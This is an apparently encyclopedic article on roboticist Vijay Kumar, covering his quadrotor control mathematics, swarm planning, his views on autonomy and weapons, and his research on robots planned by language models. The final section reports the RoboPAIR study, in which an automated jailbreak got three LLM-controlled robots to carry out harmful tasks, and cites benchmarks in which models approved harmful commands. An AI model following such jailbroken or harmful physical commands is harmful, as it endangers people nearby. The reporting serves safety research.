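# Vijay Kumar on robot swarms and the safety of robots controlled by language models

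## Who is Vijay Kumar, and how do his robot swarms work?

Vijay Kumar (born 1962) is an Indian American roboticist and the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). His best-known work is on small four-rotor aircraft that plan their own movements and fly in coordinated groups. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, he called the word "drones" pejorative, because to him it means something dumb and pre-programmed, and said the right term is "aerial robot". In robotics, a swarm is a group of robots that do a task together, each acting largely on local information.

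### Career

Kumar earned his first degree at the Indian Institute of Technology, Kanpur, and his doctorate at Ohio State University in 1987, according to the World Economic Forum's *Vijay Kumar* profile. At Ohio State he worked on a six-legged walking machine that weighed close to 7,000 pounds. Each of the eighteen hydraulic motors that moved its joints had its own computer, and a nineteenth computer coordinated the rest. For his thesis he worked out how to coordinate the legs, particularly the pressures in the hydraulic cylinders, so that the machine walked efficiently. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that, in hindsight, the machine should have been much smaller.

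He joined the Penn faculty in the same year. Penn Engineering's *School Leadership* page lists department chair, deputy dean and director of the GRASP Laboratory, Penn's robotics centre, among his later posts there. In 2012 and 2013 he was assistant director for robotics and cyber-physical systems (machines in which software runs physical equipment) at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He became dean in July 2015. Penn reappointed him in 2021 for a term to June 2027, as Lerner reported in *Vijay Kumar Reappointed Dean of Penn Engineering* (2021). In November 2026 it extended the term to 30 June 2029, subject to the trustees' approval, as Arun Kumar reported in *Vijay Kumar’s appointment as Penn engineering dean extended* (2026). The same article lists the Ivy League's first undergraduate degree in artificial intelligence among the initiatives of his tenure.

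Kumar also founded Exyn Technologies with Nader Elm in 2014. Its software lets aerial and other robots navigate without GPS, a preloaded map or a constant communications link, and underground mining was an early market, according to GRASP Lab's *Exyn Technologies goes public with a robot that maps where humans can’t*. Mines are dark, and propellers kick up dust that obscures a camera's view, so Exyn's robots use lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that staff were fitting fist-sized lidar units to off-the-shelf quadcopters. Exyn sold shares to the public in May 2026, partly to repay about $6 million to lenders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It is still a small business, reporting 2025 revenue of $5.8 million, and it puts the gross proceeds of the offering at about $19.4 million. On 22 November 2026 its audit committee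 concluded that investors should no longer rely on the accounts for the first two quarters of the year because of errors in accounting for convertible notes, according to Earnings Feed's *Exyn Technologies, Inc.: Non-reliance on prior interim financials (EXYN Form 8-K)* (2026).

Since 2024, Kumar has co-written papers on robots that take their plans from a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can answer questions, reason, and write instructions in words or code. Developers give LLMs training, called alignment, that is meant to keep their output in line with human values, for example by making them refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Kumar and his co-authors used a method called RoboPAIR to show that jailbreaks work on robots, then built a guardrail, RoboGuard, to block the harmful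 plans. In an LLM-controlled robot, the model only chooses the plan. Ordinary control software carries it out, and Kumar had already spent decades working on that kind of software.

### Four rotors, six degrees of freedom

A quadrotor can move along three axes and rotate about three, so its controller has to manage six quantities with only four motors. Kumar called this "sort of an unfair problem mathematically" in *SciCafe*, a public talk at the American Museum of Natural History in March 2016.

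In the standard model, which Mellinger and Kumar set out in *Minimum Snap Trajectory Generation and Control for Quadrotors* (2011), each rotor produces a force F = kω², where ω is the speed at which it spins and k is a constant. A rotor that spins 10% faster therefore lifts 21% more. Each rotor also twists the frame in the direction opposite to its spin, and this twist grows with ω² too. One pair of opposite rotors spins clockwise and the other counterclockwise, so at equal speeds the four twists cancel and the craft hovers without turning.

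Changing the rotor speeds gives four kinds of command. Speeding up all four rotors makes the craft climb. Speeding up one rotor and slowing the one opposite tilts the craft about one axis, and doing the same with the other pair tilts it about the other axis. Speeding up one pair of opposite rotors and slowing the other pair turns the craft on the spot, because the total lift stays the same but the rotors' twists no longer cancel.

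A quadrotor has no motor for sideways motion, so it moves sideways by tilting, which points part of its thrust to the side. At a tilt of 10 degrees, a craft that holds its height accelerates sideways at about 1.7 metres per second squared and needs only about 1.5% more thrust than in a hover. Its position and tilt are therefore not independent, so it can't slide to the left while staying level.

All of this depends on fast corrections, which Kumar described as three nested feedback loops. The innermost corrects the craft's orientation about every millisecond. The next corrects position and velocity roughly every 10 milliseconds, and the outermost plans the route roughly every 100 milliseconds.

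The innermost loop needs an inertial measurement unit, a sensor that reports rotation and acceleration, and it must be light enough to fly and cheap enough to buy. The price of these sensors explains much of the timing of Kumar's work. The four-rotor layout is about a hundred years old, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast, and his group had been trying to build small flying robots since 2000. Their early designs had eight rotors spread evenly over a sphere so that the craft could push in any direction, but they were too heavy for their strength. By his account, the car industry made the difference. Every manufacturer had to fit airbags, which need accelerometers to detect a crash, and mass production drove the price down. American defence research money had helped the sensors mature, though it wasn't spent with small flying robots in mind. Computers had also improved, and between 2007 and 2009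 the lab got its quadrotors to sense, compute and manoeuvre on board.

Kumar also wanted the robots to be small because smaller craft are more agile. A craft's maximum angular acceleration is inversely proportional to its length, so a robot half the size can change its rate of rotation twice as fast. Smaller robots also recover better from knocks. He told the museum audience that his lab bought fewer Band-Aids after it switched to the smaller machines.

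### Minimum-snap trajectories

Mellinger and Kumar planned a quadrotor's path through a series of points by finding the smoothest curve through them, because a quadrotor following straight lines would have to stop at every corner. Their contribution was to choose a measure of smoothness that matches what the motors have to do.

The measure is snap, the fourth derivative of position with respect to time. (Velocity is the first derivative, acceleration the second and jerk the third.) If r(t) is the position of the craft, their method finds the path that minimises

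∫ |d⁴r/dt⁴|² dt,

which is the squared snap added up over the whole flight.

The method minimises snap, the fourth derivative of position, because the craft steers by tilting. To accelerate in some direction, it must point its thrust there, so acceleration fixes the tilt. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, then fixes how fast the craft must rotate. Snap, the rate at which jerk changes, fixes how quickly that rotation must speed up or slow down, which the craft can only do by running opposite rotors at different speeds. Keeping snap low avoids sudden large differences between motor speeds, so the motors can follow the path. The command that turns the craft to a new heading depends on only the second derivative of the heading angle, so the method minimises the square of that derivative.

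The same reasoning makes the computation tractable. A quadrotor's state has twelve numbers, but Mellinger and Kumar showed that four of them (the three position coordinates and the heading) and their derivatives determine the other eight and the motor commands. Engineers call this property differential flatness. A planner can draw a smooth curve in those four quantities and then calculate the tilts and thrusts from it.

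The simplest case is a straight flight of one metre from rest to rest, with time t running from 0 to 1. The minimum-snap solution is the polynomial s(t) = 35t⁴ − 84t⁵ + 70t⁶ − 20t⁷. Its velocity is 140t³(1 − t)³, so the craft speeds up gradually, moves fastest at the halfway point and slows gradually to a stop. Velocity, acceleration and jerk are all zero at both ends. For longer routes, the planner joins several such polynomials and can add corridors that the craft must stay inside. The result is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. By 2016, Kumar's robots were replanning 20 or 30 times a second.

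Slowing down a plan of this kind will always bring it within the limits of the motors. If the craft flies the same curve in twice the time, the snap falls to a sixteenth at every point. As the flight time increases further, the commands approach those for hovering.

In tests, a quadrotor flew through a hoop that someone had just thrown. It reached 3.6 metres per second and pitched to 60 degrees, and its position error stayed under 8 centimetres even on the hardest permitted throw. It also flew the same path through three fixed hoops in 8 seconds and in 4, but was less accurate on the faster run. These are strong results for 2011, but the craft's position, orientation and velocity came from a Vicon motion-capture system, which used cameras mounted around the room. Its onboard sensors measured only its rotation rate.

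### How a group avoids collisions

Planning for a team of robots as if it were a single machine is much harder than planning for each robot separately, because each added robot multiplies the number of arrangements to search. To avoid this, Kumar based his software on three principles he took from ants and starlings: each robot acts independently, each uses local information, and no robot depends on who its neighbours are.

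The last of these, which he calls anonymity, helps prevent collisions. If the robots are interchangeable, any robot can go to any goal, so the planner can assign goals in a way that keeps the robots from colliding. Turpin, Michael and Kumar (2014) built a method on this idea in *CAPT*, short for concurrent assignment and planning of trajectories. Turpin (2014) gives the full proofs in *Safe, Scalable, and Complete Motion Planning of Large Teams of Interchangeable Robots*, a dissertation that Kumar supervised. The planner pairs robots with goals so that the sum of the squared straight-line distances is as small as possible. All the robots then travel in straight lines, leaving at the same time and arriving at the same time.

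For example, two robots might start at (0,0) and (4,0), with goals at (0,3) and (4,3). If each robot flies straight ahead, it covers a distance of 3, and the squared distances add up to 9 + 9 = 18. If they swap goals, each flies a diagonal of length 5, and the sum is 25 + 25 = 50. The method picks the straight-ahead paths because their sum is smaller. On the diagonal paths, the robots would collide at (2, 1.5).

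Plain distance would also have given the right answer here, but it can fail to distinguish a safe plan from a collision. If two robots start at positions 0 and 1 on a line, with goals at 1 and 2, each can move up one place, or the rear robot can travel two places while the front one stays where it is. The total distance is 2 either way, but in the second plan the rear robot flies straight through the other. The squared distances add up to 1 + 1 = 2 for the first plan and 4 for the second, so choosing the smaller sum avoids the collision.

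The guarantee holds if every robot fits inside a sphere of radius R and the starting points are more than 2√2 R apart, centre to centre, as are the goals. The proof compares an arrow drawn from one robot to another at the start with the same arrow at the finish. In the best pairing of robots with goals, the two arrows are never more than 90 degrees apart, because otherwise swapping the two robots' goals would lower the total cost. The worst case is therefore a turn of exactly 90 degrees during the flight. With equal gaps at start and finish, the two robots are then closest halfway, when the distance between them has shrunk by a factor of √2. A gap of more than 2√2 R at the ends leaves more than 2R in the middle, so the two spheres cannot touch. For robots 21 centimetres across, the required spacing is about 30 centimetres between centres.

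To minimize snap, the robots keep their straight lines but move along them according to the seventh-degree polynomial above instead of at constant speed. The best pairing stays the same.

The number of ways to pair robots with goals grows quickly, from 40,320 for 8 robots to more than two quintillion for 20. The planner doesn't have to try them all, because a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of robots, so twice as many robots would take about eight times as long. Turpin reports that 400 robots and 400 goals typically took under ten seconds on an ordinary laptop.

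That is good enough for hundreds of robots. Kumar told his 2016 audience that algorithms like those his lab was showing would scale to half a million, but for central planning this can't be right. At cubic growth, the same laptop would need something like 600 years. The claim is more plausible for methods that use only local information. In Turpin's version, each robot starts with a goal, and whenever two robots come within communication range, they swap goals if that lowers their combined cost. Every swap lowers the total cost, so the swapping eventually stops, though not always at the best pairing, because some improvements need three robots to trade at once. In rare cases, when separate clusters of robots meet, some may already be too close together for the guarantee to apply. Turpin never saw this in hundreds of millions of simulated exchanges and describes ways to repair it.

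The assumptions behind the central method's guarantee matter more in practice. The guarantee requires a space without obstacles, robots that follow their paths without error, and perfect knowledge of every robot's position. A later chapter of the dissertation deals with obstacles. Perfect knowledge of position was available in the laboratory but not outside it.

### Swarms in flight

In *Towards A Swarm of Agile Micro Quadrotors* (2012), Kushleyev, Kumar and Mellinger describe the robots they built, which flew the lab's best-known formations. Each weighed 73 grams, measured 21 centimetres across and could flip right over in 0.4 seconds. The experiments used up to 20 of them, according to *Crazyswarm*, a later paper on a larger indoor swarm. The robots estimated and controlled their orientation on board but relied on an external system for their position.

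Turpin's tests also relied on motion-capture cameras to track the robots. Eight quadrotors flew to one set of random goals after another without coming close to a collision. A separate experiment tested a decentralised method for holding a formation, in which each robot plans from the trajectories its neighbours last sent. Turpin deliberately dropped messages between four quadrotors, and they closed up into the required shape at the same rate when only 40% of the messages got through as when all of them did. A swarm needs to tolerate lost messages outdoors, though here too the messages were simulated and cameras tracked the robots.

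"We have cheated", Kumar told the museum audience after showing his videos. The cameras computed each robot's position 100 to 200 times a second and sent it to the robot, a setup he compared to "having GPS on steroids". This is far from what he calls true autonomy, which allows no such outside help.

Without the cameras, the robot has to carry its own sensors, and their weight becomes the obstacle. The laser scanner on one of the lab's self-navigating craft weighed about 370 grams, five times as much as an entire micro quadrotor from the 2012 swarm. Rotorcraft use roughly 200 watts for every kilogram they lift, so carrying the scanner alone took more than 70 watts. As a lighter alternative, Giuseppe Loianno, a researcher in the group, built a quadrotor that flew using a Samsung phone's camera, processor and motion sensors. The software picked out features in the scene 30 times a second, estimated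 their distance, and worked out the craft's movement from how they shifted. Engineers call this technique visual-inertial odometry.

*VIO-Swarm* (Weinstein, Cho and colleagues, 2020) extended it to a group. The team, which included Loianno and Kumar, flew up to 12 quadrotors in formation, indoors and outdoors. One camera and an inertial unit on each robot replaced the earlier motion-capture system, and each robot estimated its own position on board without GPS. Twenty robots had flown with motion capture eight years earlier, but flying 12 without it matters more for this problem, because nobody can install motion capture in a collapsed building.

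Someone still has to give the robots a task and a frame of reference for it, unlike a flock of birds, which can manage with local cues because nobody assigns it a task. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kumar gave the example of ordering a swarm to surround a building and protect it from intruders. However well the robots keep track of themselves and their neighbours, he said, "I have to tell them where the building is."

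## What does Kumar say about autonomy and the misuse of swarms?

Kumar has argued publicly for swarms mostly in talks built around video, and the robots in the early videos relied on a good deal of outside help. In *Robots that fly ... and cooperate*, a TED talk, Kumar (2012) showed 20 small quadrotors changing formation within inches of one another, teams lifting loads too heavy for a single robot, and robots assembling cube-shaped frames from a blueprint. He told the audience that motion-capture cameras guided all of them.

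One robot in the talk, a larger craft, used its own camera and laser scanner instead of the external cameras. It entered a building for the first time, recorded features such as doorways and furniture, and used them to calculate its position 100 times a second. Frank Shen, who helped develop the algorithms, commanded it remotely. Kumar said it could also explore alone by heading for the places where its map had the least information.

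In *The future of flying robots*, a 2015 talk at TEDxPenn, Kumar explained why one such robot isn't enough. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, his team sent an aerial robot into a damaged building on the back of a ground robot, to save battery power. When they reached a collapsed doorway, the aerial robot took off and flew over it. The two robots mapped three storeys at a resolution of five centimetres, but this took two and a half hours, and Kumar reckoned that a rescuer might wait two and a half minutes. He wanted to send in a hundred small robots instead. If they could split the work perfectly, they would finish in three minutes, but something would also have to combine their maps. In *Swarms of Aerial Robots*, his 2016 museum talk, Kumar conceded that robots this small can't carry the computers to do that, and suggested using servers in the back of a truck.

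In the 2015 talk, Kumar described two other uses for swarms. In orchards, robots counted the fruit on each tree, estimated its leaf area and looked for yellowing leaves. Kumar projected that farms could raise yields by about 10% and cut inputs such as water by 25%. In the second use, an emergency call sends a swarm to surround a building and film it before the police arrive. He joked that his team had shot the video in South America, in case anyone was present from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airspace.

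He closed with the poster for *The Swarm*, a film about killer bees. He said that even its line "its enemy is man" was true, because people stand between the technology and its uses. TED's shorter cut, transcribed in Amara's *The future of flying robots*, leaves out the emergency scenario and the poster.

In his later interviews, Kumar spends more time on what robots can't do. Rasiel (2017), in *Smart Swarms with Vijay Kumar*, spoke with him about setting realistic expectations for robotics, and Robohub's *Coordination, Cooperation, and Collaboration with Vijay Kumar* (2020) covered why the field has yet to match science fiction. In a long conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published on 8 September 2019, he said that engineers could already build a car that drives itself in a parking lot, but asked whether it could cope with the streets of Naples or Mumbai. He thought roboticists had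 no systematic way to say how much harder the second problem is. He also wasn't impressed by computers that win at board games, because a board game is as orderly as a Henry Ford assembly line.

### What counts as autonomy

In the 2019 interview, Kumar also defines autonomy strictly, and most of the 2012 demonstrations would not meet his definition. A robot has "true autonomy" if it can navigate with no pilot, no communication with a base station, no outside source of position, and no prior map or model of what might happen. He treats all of these as infrastructure that can fail. Tall buildings block GPS, Wi-Fi drops out, and an opponent can easily jam a radio link. He hesitates to call people infrastructure, but a pilot is infrastructure for a robot that needs one.

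This is a test of navigation, and it leaves open who chose the destination. That helps explain an apparent contradiction in Kumar's remarks about the word "drone". According to Scientific American, he explained his dislike of the word to a conference on civilian drones by saying of his robots, "They think for themselves". Yet in a late-2012 profile in Penn's alumni magazine, Wolman quotes him as saying, "A person is always telling them what to do." The two remarks are consistent if a person sets the task and the robot works out how to do it. The same profile says people in the Air Force dislike "drone" for the opposite reason, because they think it wrongly suggests a machine acting independently. In explaining his own dislike, Kumar said that with a drone "you could hit the wrong target", but that a smart aircraft doesn't miss, which is an awkward example for someone trying to keep his work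 apart from weapons.

Ants are Kumar's model for how a group can work without a leader. In the 2012 talk he showed desert ants carrying a piece of fig back to their nest. No ant was in charge, and they didn't communicate explicitly. They coordinated by sensing the load and their neighbours. On the podcast he added that an ant still walks after losing a leg, and that a colony recruits helpers for large pieces of food and forms chains to cross gaps. He wants a swarm to have sturdy individuals and to reorganise when it loses some of them.

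A robot swarm differs from an ant colony in how it gets its task. A person assigns the swarm its task in terms of places, so the robots have to build an explicit common map as they work, which an ant colony never does. Kumar still takes this approach, and the abstract of a 2026 lecture describes aerial and ground robots that share maps labelled with what things are and exchange information whenever they happen to have a connection.

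### Safety, learning and the cost of reliability

Kumar told Fridman that a robot planning a path may aim for the shortest time, the smoothest motion or the least energy, but "you cannot compromise safety". In mathematical terms, efficiency is the objective and safety is a constraint, so the planner rejects any path that leads to a collision, however fast it is. The planner might accept a collision that saved enough time if collisions only lowered a path's score. The robot has only a fraction of a second to decide, so it often chooses a path that is safe but not quite the best.

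The constraint protects only against obstacles the robot knows about, so safety also depends on perception. Machine learning had done well at perception by 2019, and Kumar credited it with most of the recent progress in recognising objects. But he knew of no fielded system that had learned the right behaviour, and he called going directly "from pixels to motor currents" the holy grail of laboratory work.

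Kumar's own group had used a modest kind of learning for years. Airflow pushes a craft away from the ground when it flies low and sucks it upwards when it flies near a ceiling, and rotor blades bend in fast flight. Modelling all this would be tedious, so the robots repeated a manoeuvre and adjusted a few parameters each time. He expected future work to combine learning with conventional models.

His statement about fielded systems is now out of date. Boston Dynamics said in 2024 that the walking software on its commercial four-legged robot Spot includes a component trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In the same year Tesla began wide release of driver-assistance software in which neural networks turn camera images into steering and braking, though a driver still had to watch. In April 2025 a quadrotor from Delft University of Technology beat human racing champions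 in Abu Dhabi, using a neural network that sent commands straight to the motors. The race was held on a prepared course, so it is weaker evidence about fielded systems than Spot and the Tesla software, which are products. Kumar's forecast about combining methods has been more accurate, since Spot's learned component adjusts a conventional model-based controller.

Kumar's other doubt was about data. Computer vision then detected objects about 90% of the time, by his estimate, and he believed that going to 99% and then to 99.9% would take exponentially more data. He offered this as a belief, without measurements. It does agree with a common finding in machine learning, that error falls as a power of the amount of data:

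error ∝ D^(−α)

Here D is the amount of data and α is a number that depends on the task. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 10^(1/α) times as much data. If α were 0.5, each of Kumar's two steps would need 100 times as much data, and the two together would need 10,000 times as much. If α were 0.25, each step would need 10,000 times as much.

Simulation has made some of that data easy to produce, and both Spot's walking and drone racing have benefited. Data from the real world remains scarce. In a podcast from the Association for Advancing Automation, Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University says that robots have no supply of data comparable to what language models get from the internet, and that simulation can't cover every unusual case. So Kumar's worry still applies to the rare events that matter most for safety. His related claim, that the electricity needed would make the approach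 unviable without better methods, looks weaker. He put data centres at 2% of American electricity use in 2014. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate for 2023 was 4.4%, and developers have kept building more data centres.

### Keeping people in the picture

In 2019 Kumar said, "I don't think we should ever think about robots without human in the picture". He had put less emphasis on people three years earlier, when a member of the museum audience asked about talking to robots in ordinary language. He replied then that human interaction was important but "not what we do in the lab". On the podcast he called it almost mandatory. He described people as commanders who give a robot orders, collaborators who might carry an object with it, and bystanders it has to take into account. He didn't think one theory would cover all three roles.

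Kumar was wary of relying on a person as a safety backup. He said drivers who hand control to a car find it very hard to take over again when needed, and he thought it might help if the car monitored their eyes for signs of inattention. Taking over is even harder with a robot that passes his own test of autonomy. A craft that doesn't need a radio link can keep working when the link fails, but nobody can call it back while it is out of contact. That is usually acceptable for a robot mapping a collapsed building, but with an armed robot it removes the last chance for a person to intervene.

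### Only one has to arrive

Kumar was reluctant to discuss weapons in public. When about a dozen students protested outside his building in 2012, he told Wolman that they were confusing his robots with military drones used overseas, and that the lab's work "isn't remotely related to that". Around the same time, a Vice reporter asked him for *Swarming Robots Won't Kill Us All* how someone might use the robots to kill. Kumar agreed that people could do harm with them, and noted that nuclear physics had produced both MRI scanners and bombs. But he hesitated for 15 seconds over the details and said he wasn't sure he wanted readers to know. In 2016 he told the museum audience that surveillance and warfare were uses "many of us are not really interested in".

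By 2019 he was more direct, telling Fridman that it is "very easy to weaponize robots". Swarms worried him in particular. Getting a swarm to do something useful reliably is really hard, but getting it to destroy a target is much easier if only one of its robots has to reach the target.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose 20 robots succeed or fail independently of one another. If each works 95% of the time and the task needs all 20, the mission succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the 20 robots are attackers and each has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). To reduce that chance to 5%, the defender would have to stop each attacker about 99.7% of the time.

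The assumption of independence matters because a single jammer might disable every attacker at once. If all 20 always succeeded or failed together, the chance of a hit would fall back to 10%. Robots that don't rely on GPS or radio are harder to jam, so the abilities in Kumar's test of autonomy would also make an attacking swarm more dangerous, although he developed them for places such as collapsed buildings.

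The example also makes useful swarms look more fragile than they have to be. A team carrying a beam may need every robot, but a team mapping a building can lose a few. If 17 out of 20 were enough, a team of the same robots, each 95% reliable, would succeed about 98% of the time. Ants interest Kumar largely because they have this kind of resilience. His argument is strongest for tasks that can't tolerate any losses.

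### The "good guys" and the spread of the technology

Kumar answered his own worry with what he called his favourite saying: if somebody had to develop this technology, "wouldn't you rather the good guys do it?" People who understand how swarms work can anticipate misuse and defend against it. He told Fridman that his group was researching such defences and pointed to a National Academies report on countering unmanned aircraft.

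The same research can help an attacker. In a student newspaper column, *Robots don't kill people*, Boots (2014), then a robotics student at Penn, wrote that the capabilities Kumar was developing for search and rescue are those a "seek-and-destroy" robot needs. Collin Boots wasn't attacking Kumar. He thought it impossible to separate core technologies from their military potential, and argued that a robot able to decide not to kill would improve on a land mine. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, by contrast, campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. He wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that all the components of such a weapon already existed by 2015. His examples included quadcopters flying sideways through narrow slots and in large formations. He didn't name Kumar, but Kumar's 2012 talk had shown very similar feats.

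Kumar's reply is a good argument for studying defence, but a weaker one for publishing everything, since an attacker can read the same papers. Restraint by one laboratory would have achieved more in 2012, when his group was well ahead of most others, than in 2019. By then, as he said himself, a high-school student could build a quadrotor from a kit, with the low-level control already automated. Ludovic Righetti and Vincent Boulanin look for something between secrecy and full openness. According to NYU Tandon's *Navigating the Dual-Use Dilemma*, they propose education in responsible innovation, incentives to assess risks, moderation of shared content, and red lines for unacceptable uses.

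Much of Kumar's government funding is military, though this doesn't prove that his research is meant for weapons. Scientific American reported that protesters had wrongly inferred such a purpose from his grants. Kumar received $5.5 million from the Defense Department in 2015 and another $2.03 million since 2017 for research on drones that navigate by themselves, according to 34th Street Magazine's *In the GRASP of Death* (2026). The US Army Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, have also sponsored his group. Military funding is normal in the field. Daniel Koditschek, a Penn colleague, told the magazine that about 85% of his own career funding had come from the Defense Department. He also said he had been wrong to think he needn't worry about the implications of his research. In 2021 Ghost Robotics, a company founded by Penn graduates, displayed a robot dog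 with a rifle, and Koditschek publicly demanded that it stop using his laboratory's name.

Kumar's spin-off, Exyn, has also moved closer to defence. The company once stated on its website that it did not support weaponising its systems and opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons. 34th Street Magazine reported that by 29 March 2026 that page was no longer accessible and a subsidiary called Range was advertising its work on "the future of robotic warfare". An Exyn executive said the policy on weapons was functionally unchanged. According to the magazine, Kumar holds stock in Exyn but takes no part in its decisions.

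### Swarms in war, and the rules

Small drones are now common weapons. Most still fly alone, under a pilot's control or on a set course, but some now attack in coordinated groups. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones that coordinated the timing of their strikes with one another. These groups were much smaller than the formations of 20 in Kumar's videos, but they had to work under fire and without motion-capture cameras. In 2012 Kumar said his lab's work was unrelated to military drones. That was reasonable when the best-known military drones were large, remotely piloted aircraft, but it would be hard to defend now that armies use many small quadrotors.

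The US Air Force is also developing a larger uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside piloted ones, as The Nation (2024) described. American rules currently forbid weapons to fire with true autonomy, according to 34th Street Magazine, but the Pentagon's directive, revised in 2023, is looser. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and requires senior review of some systems. The magazine also reported that the Trump administration had cut almost 90% of the staff of the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm. In civil airspace, under FAA rules, a pilot needs a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time.

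The UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for further talks on autonomous weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force. Many researchers have taken sides on the issue. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". At Kumar's laboratory, Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek (2021) proposed in *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems* that roboticists agree on professional guidelines and offer governments technical advice.

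Kumar takes no position on a treaty in his TED talks, his museum talk or the Fridman interview. In 2019 he did ask for politicians who understand the subject. He said the days when they could be "agnostic to technology" are over, and he called technology "the new liberal art", something every citizen needs to understand.

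## Why do Kumar and his co-authors say chatbot safety is not enough for robots?

In a 2026 paper, Kumar and eight co-authors argue that safety training for chatbots mostly teaches a model which requests to refuse, but the harm a robot does depends on what is around it. Some of them had already built robots that take their plans from LLMs and shown how easily someone could put such robots to harmful use.

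### How a language model directs a robot

The LLM receives a request and a written description of the surroundings. It replies with a plan made from a fixed list of functions, such as "go to this place", and ordinary software carries out each step of the plan.

*SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner of this kind, which Kumar helped develop. It handles missions that leave out most of the details. In one example, a robot sent out after a storm receives only the message "Communications are down. Why?" and has to infer that it should look for damaged communications equipment. The planner's map lists regions and objects, with links showing which regions the robot can travel between and which objects it can see from each region. The planner's functions include going to a region, exploring around a point, inspecting an object and asking the user a question.

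In a simpler example of the whole cycle, a user needs to cross a river, and the map contains only a starting region and a dock. Boats are often near docks, so the LLM chooses the function that sends the robot to the dock to look for objects. The robot finds a boat there, the mapping software adds it to the map, and the LLM tells the user where it is.

Before the robot acts, a separate validator checks the plan. If the LLM has misused a function or picked a place the robot has no known way to reach, the validator sends back the error and the LLM tries again. This catches places the LLM has made up, but it doesn't test whether the mission is a good idea.

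In the real-world trials, SPINE ran on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. Everything ran on board except the LLM, GPT-4, which the robot reached over the internet. By the strict definition Kumar gave in 2019, a robot that needs such a link isn't autonomous.

Kumar co-authored both SPINE and the RoboPAIR study, which came out in October 2024, so he helps build the kind of system he warns about. Choi reported in the IEEE Spectrum article *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that the RoboPAIR team didn't want researchers to stop using LLMs in robotics, and that the team had used LLMs to plan inspection and disaster-response missions.

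### The RoboPAIR result

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues tested an automated jailbreak on three systems: the Unitree Go2, a robot dog already on sale; a Jackal with a GPT-4o planner; and NVIDIA's Dolphins, a self-driving model that they tested on short video clips. The jailbreak had a 100% success rate on all three. The Go2's alignment did stop most plain requests for harmful actions, only 8% of which succeeded.

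The researchers had full access to one system and partial access to another, and could only converse with the third, so the result doesn't depend on one weak design. But they chose a short list of harmful tasks, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The attacks succeeded on every task, which shows that these three systems had no dependable defence. The tests didn't measure how often an attack would work on a different robot, or on one built today.

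The paper also concludes that LLM-controlled robots are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". That claim went beyond the evidence in 2024, since the Go2 often refused plain requests, but later studies support it better. Lindahl (2025) reported on a study from King's College London, the University of Birmingham and Carnegie Mellon University in which every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), models controlling a medical robot broke the safety rules on 54.4% of harmful instructions on average. Newer models therefore remain vulnerable, and some follow harmful instructions without a jailbreak.

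### Publishing the weakness

Before releasing the paper, the team sent a draft to leading AI companies and to the three manufacturers. Wojcik (2024) wrote in *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities* that Penn was working with the companies to improve their testing. None of the manufacturers replied to IEEE Spectrum's requests for comment.

Alexander Robey, the first author, defended publication by saying that "systems become safer when you find their weaknesses". In the paper, he and his co-authors added that public attacks on chatbots had led to stronger defences, and that it was better to find such problems before robots became more capable. They conceded that the case against publishing may be stronger for robots than for chatbots, because the harm would be physical. But they argued that these robots couldn't yet do anything catastrophic, and that an attacker would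 need physical access to the Jackal or the Go2.

That was a reasonable judgement about three robots in 2024, but it gets weaker as robots improve. The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect, because a chatbot company can retrain its own model after someone publishes an attack. According to the same paper, most robot companies use another firm's model over the internet and may be unable to retrain it, so a published attack could stay useful for longer.

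In Penn's announcement, Kumar said, "We must address intrinsic vulnerabilities before deploying AI-enabled robots in the real world." He added that the group was developing a way to verify that robots take only actions that conform to social norms. George Pappas, the senior author, said more bluntly that LLMs were "just not safe enough" when combined with the physical world. The Go2 was already on sale when Kumar made his statement, so at least one product had already failed to meet his condition. He didn't say how a company would know that it had addressed a vulnerability well enough.

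Reactions from outside the team varied. Bruce Schneier's security blog introduced the finding with "Surprising no one", according to Vumetric's *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024). Amin Karbasi, a Yale professor and chief scientist at the company Robust Intelligence, told IEEE Spectrum that the finding took the potential harm of jailbreaking "to an entirely new level". Hakki Sevil, a roboticist at the University of West Florida, thought the results showed that LLMs don't really understand context or consequences. He wanted people to oversee robots in sensitive settings, and suggested that models with more awareness of their situation would be harder to jailbreak. Kumar and his co-authors based their next argument on context.

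### Why context matters

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a paper in Science Robotics, calls for layered guardrails that take account of context. Its nine authors include Kumar, Pappas and Fazl Barez of Oxford. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) explains that a chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous whoever asks, but a robot has to judge whether an ordinary action is dangerous in its current surroundings. Pappas's example is hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that the robot's movement can be exactly the same in both cases.

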